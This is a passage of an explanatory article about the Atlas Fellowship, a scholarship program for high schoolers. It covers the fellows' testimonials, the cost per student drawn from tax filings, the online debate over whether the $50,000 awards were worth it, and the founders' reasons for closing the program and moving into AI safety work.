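No survey results from 2023 appear to be public. The fellowship's tax return for that year, reproduced by Intellispect, listed better analytical abilities and more confidence among the program's main effects but gave no figures. Its 2022 return, shown on Impala, used almost the same words, so the passage is poor evidence about either year.

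### What fellows said

In the most specific testimonial on the Atlas Fellowship's website, a 2022 fellow from Singapore said the classes on AGI and the program's encouragement to be ambitious led to later helping to develop a proposal for an international AI verification agency. Such an agency would presumably check whether countries or companies were keeping to agreed limits on AI. It is unclear whether anyone acted on the proposal, which was part of a report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction.

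Other testimonials are more general. A Canadian fellow from 2022 expected the program to have lasting effects on her decisions and her confidence in discussing her opinions openly. A Moldovan fellow from the same year said Atlas had made her question beliefs she took for granted, starting with the articles in the application. A student who had tested an early version of the program thought those ten days had changed the course of his life more than any others. The fellowship chose all of these quotations to attract applicants, so they reflect the experiences of some of its happiest students.

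Fellows who wrote on the EA Forum could complain more freely, although they too had received the money. They wrote mostly about the scholarship. One expected to owe about $150,000 after attending a top American or British university, even with the award. Another could already afford college, but the prospect of the money had led them to consider a year working abroad, which their parents would probably not have funded.

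Vollmer had also polled the fellows about college costs. Of the 50 to 60 who answered, 7 had parents paying for everything and 9 already had full scholarships. Another 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or let them borrow less. This suggests most fellows had some use for the money, but a critic pointed out that respondents had a reason to exaggerate, since they may have hoped the poll would lead to more funding.

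In early 2023 one fellow wrote that most seemed to have barely touched their award money. That is consistent with figures from Siviq, a website that compiles nonprofit tax filings, which show that the fellowship owed $4.64 million at the end of 2022, nearly all of it probably unpaid awards. It still owed $1.64 million in awards at the end of 2024.

The same filings show that the $688,000 Impala lists beside the scholarship payments for 2024 was the cost of running the organisation's programs, mostly rent. The fellowship had already counted the scholarships as an expense when it awarded them. The amount it owed in awards fell by about $1.5 million during the year, which is a better estimate of how much fellows received.

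Some students also started projects. In 2023 the fellowship made grants for a digital school attendance system, an educational platform for children in Indonesia and a network of air quality sensors in India. These may have been fellows' own projects, since the fellowship had a fund for them, but the tax return does not name the people behind them. No list of what former fellows have gone on to do appears to be public. In a Manifold question about fellows' ambitious projects, Vollmer set the threshold at 20 of about 230 fellows, or just under 9 percent. The organisers thought the first summer had been transformative for a much larger share, 30 percent.

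### What each student cost

The main public dispute about Atlas began on February 24, 2023, when a former SPARC student whom the fellowship had rejected asked on the EA Forum why high schoolers needed $50,000 each. The critic correctly put the total for the prizes and the project fund at $6.74 million, and estimated that with instructors and the venue, each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000.

Tax filings released later show that the critic's estimate was close. The fellowship spent $8.11 million in 2022, or about $73,000 for each of the 111 students who attended. Dividing by the 100 main awards instead gives $81,000, which is within the critic's range.

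| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $8.11 million | $4.46 million |
| Grants and scholarships | $6.11 million | $1.02 million |
| Students who attended | 111 | 88 |
| Cost per student | $73,000 | $51,000 |
| Cost per student without grants and scholarships | $18,000 | $39,000 |

The split for 2022 comes from an Impala page that labels the figures 2023, but the total matches the one Siviq gives for 2022. Cause IQ shows expenses of only $3.53 million for 2022, which would cut the cost per student by more than half. Its figures seem to come from an earlier version of the return. The later version probably counts the full value of scholarships that the fellowship had promised but not yet paid.

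The second year cost less per student because the awards were smaller, but other spending per student roughly doubled. Spending on salaries and benefits rose from $171,000 to $734,000, and spending on premises, offices and computing from $662,000 to $1.32 million, while the number of students fell. Part of the increase may only reflect whose accounts the bills appeared in, since the Centre for Effective Altruism, which received the first grant on the fellowship's behalf, could have paid some early ones. Subtracting the rent the fellowship earned in 2023 lowers the second year's non-award spending to about $35,000 per student, still nearly twice the first year's.

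### Whether the money was well spent

The critic compared these costs with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, and estimated that giving it $50,000 would save more than ten lives. At $5,000 per life, the money Atlas spent in 2022 could have saved about 1,600 people. For donors who thought this way, Atlas had to do a great deal of good to justify its cost.

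The fellow who became a junior counselor replied that the first group would together save more than 2,000 lives, based on the projects they had begun. That would have matched a $10 million donation to the malaria charity at the same cost per life saved. To reach that total, the 111 fellows would each have to save about 18 people, or a few would have to save hundreds each. The counselor admitted that the claim was anecdotal and lacked hard evidence.

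The critic also asked what Atlas achieved that SPARC and ESPR did not. Both camps had attracted talented students for years without offering scholarships, and many of their alumni had gone on to leading universities. The critic gave no cost per student for either camp, but if they cost about as much to run as Atlas did in 2022, the scholarships made Atlas roughly four times as expensive. The extra money could have been worthwhile if it attracted better students or allowed them to do more after the camp.

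Some commenters thought the $50,000 awards did attract better students. One reasoned that a few people do most of the good, so a single exceptional student could be worth more than ten very good ones. Students from rich families might also need a larger award to notice the program. The critic suspected that half the money would have attracted 80 to 90 percent of the same applicants. If awards of $25,000 would have attracted 85 of the 100 main fellows, the other $25,000 per fellow cost $2.5 million and brought in 15 more, at about $167,000 each. That could still be a good price if one of the 15 were exceptional, but the fellowship would have had to recognise such people at 17.

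Neither side had much evidence on this point. The critic cited programs that offered much smaller amounts. A commenter objected that one of them, Emergent Ventures, usually gave closer to $10,000, and that nobody had shown what kind of students another one attracted. The fellowship cut its main award to $10,000 in 2023, which provided a rough test. It still selected 99 fellows, but it published neither the number of applicants nor any comparison with the first year's students.

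Another objection was that a talent search should find people others had missed. The critic said that the fellowship found many fellows through mathematics and science olympiads and that, according to the critic's friends, many came from well-off families. A finalist who had attended another rationality camp thought the written application favoured students from elite schools, who had learned to present their ideas in the style staff liked. Nobody could settle this because the fellowship had not published data on fellows' family incomes or schools.

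The other defence was that the money gave students more choices. A commenter who had once sold software and taught mathematics to pay for early research said that $50,000 would have bought a lot of freedom. Fellows said that the award let them take gap years or avoid corporate jobs after university. The commenter compared the award to the Thiel Fellowship, which gives $100,000 to young people who are ready to start a project of their own, but Atlas fellows did not have to propose one. Others noted that EA funders already gave grants to young people with promising plans, although these took time to arrive. A fund for students who had a plan might have achieved much of the same benefit with fewer awards.

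Several commenters wanted to give the fellowship more time. The junior counselor's estimate of five to ten years would put a fair assessment of the first group between 2028 and 2033. The fellowship could have published its reasoning sooner, including how much good it expected from a typical fellow and how likely it thought a great success was. A team member declined to answer the critic's post, which contained private documents and accusations about individuals, but was interested in more careful criticism.

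The thread's best-known rumour was that Atlas had spent $10,000 on a coffee table. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs an event venue in Berkeley, replied that the table's list price was about $2,200. The table has a magnet that pulls a metal ball through sand to draw patterns. Lightcone had bought it from Atlas at that price after Vollmer decided it was excessive, so Atlas got its money back. The commenter believed the table helped people have good conversations, while another thought a $500 table would have done almost as well. Even at the rumoured price, the table would have been about 0.1 percent of the fellowship's spending in 2022. Premises and salaries made up far more of the spending but attracted less discussion.

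### Why the fellowship closed

In November 2023, Vollmer announced in a letter on the Atlas Fellowship's website that there would be no more programs, and gave three reasons. He had wanted to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funding for programs like Atlas had changed and was unlikely to support the expansion. FTX, one of the two main funders, had gone bankrupt a year earlier. At the 2023 cost per student, a program for 300 would have cost about $15 million a year, more than three times what the fellowship received in donations that year. A larger program might have cost less per student, but it would still have needed much more in donations.

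Vollmer also wrote that the program had helped talented students pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". This is compatible with the high survey scores, since a student can love a camp and still keep the plans she already had. He said the decision followed a thorough evaluation of the program's effects, but the fellowship does not seem to have published that evaluation. His judgment is still useful because he had led the program and had little reason to understate its success. But he did not say how much he had hoped for, so readers cannot tell whether the results were poor or only less than extraordinary.

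The remaining reason was that AI was advancing quickly, and Vollmer and other staff expected to do more good by working on its safety. At least two of the founders did so. Vollmer raised money for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might develop. In September 2025 he reported on his page on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek funding, that the group had received about $4.5 million. Von Arx worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's page about her describes her job as adversarial stress-testing, which means deliberately trying to make something fail. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists her as a mentor in 2026 and as a member of the technical staff at Nightingale.
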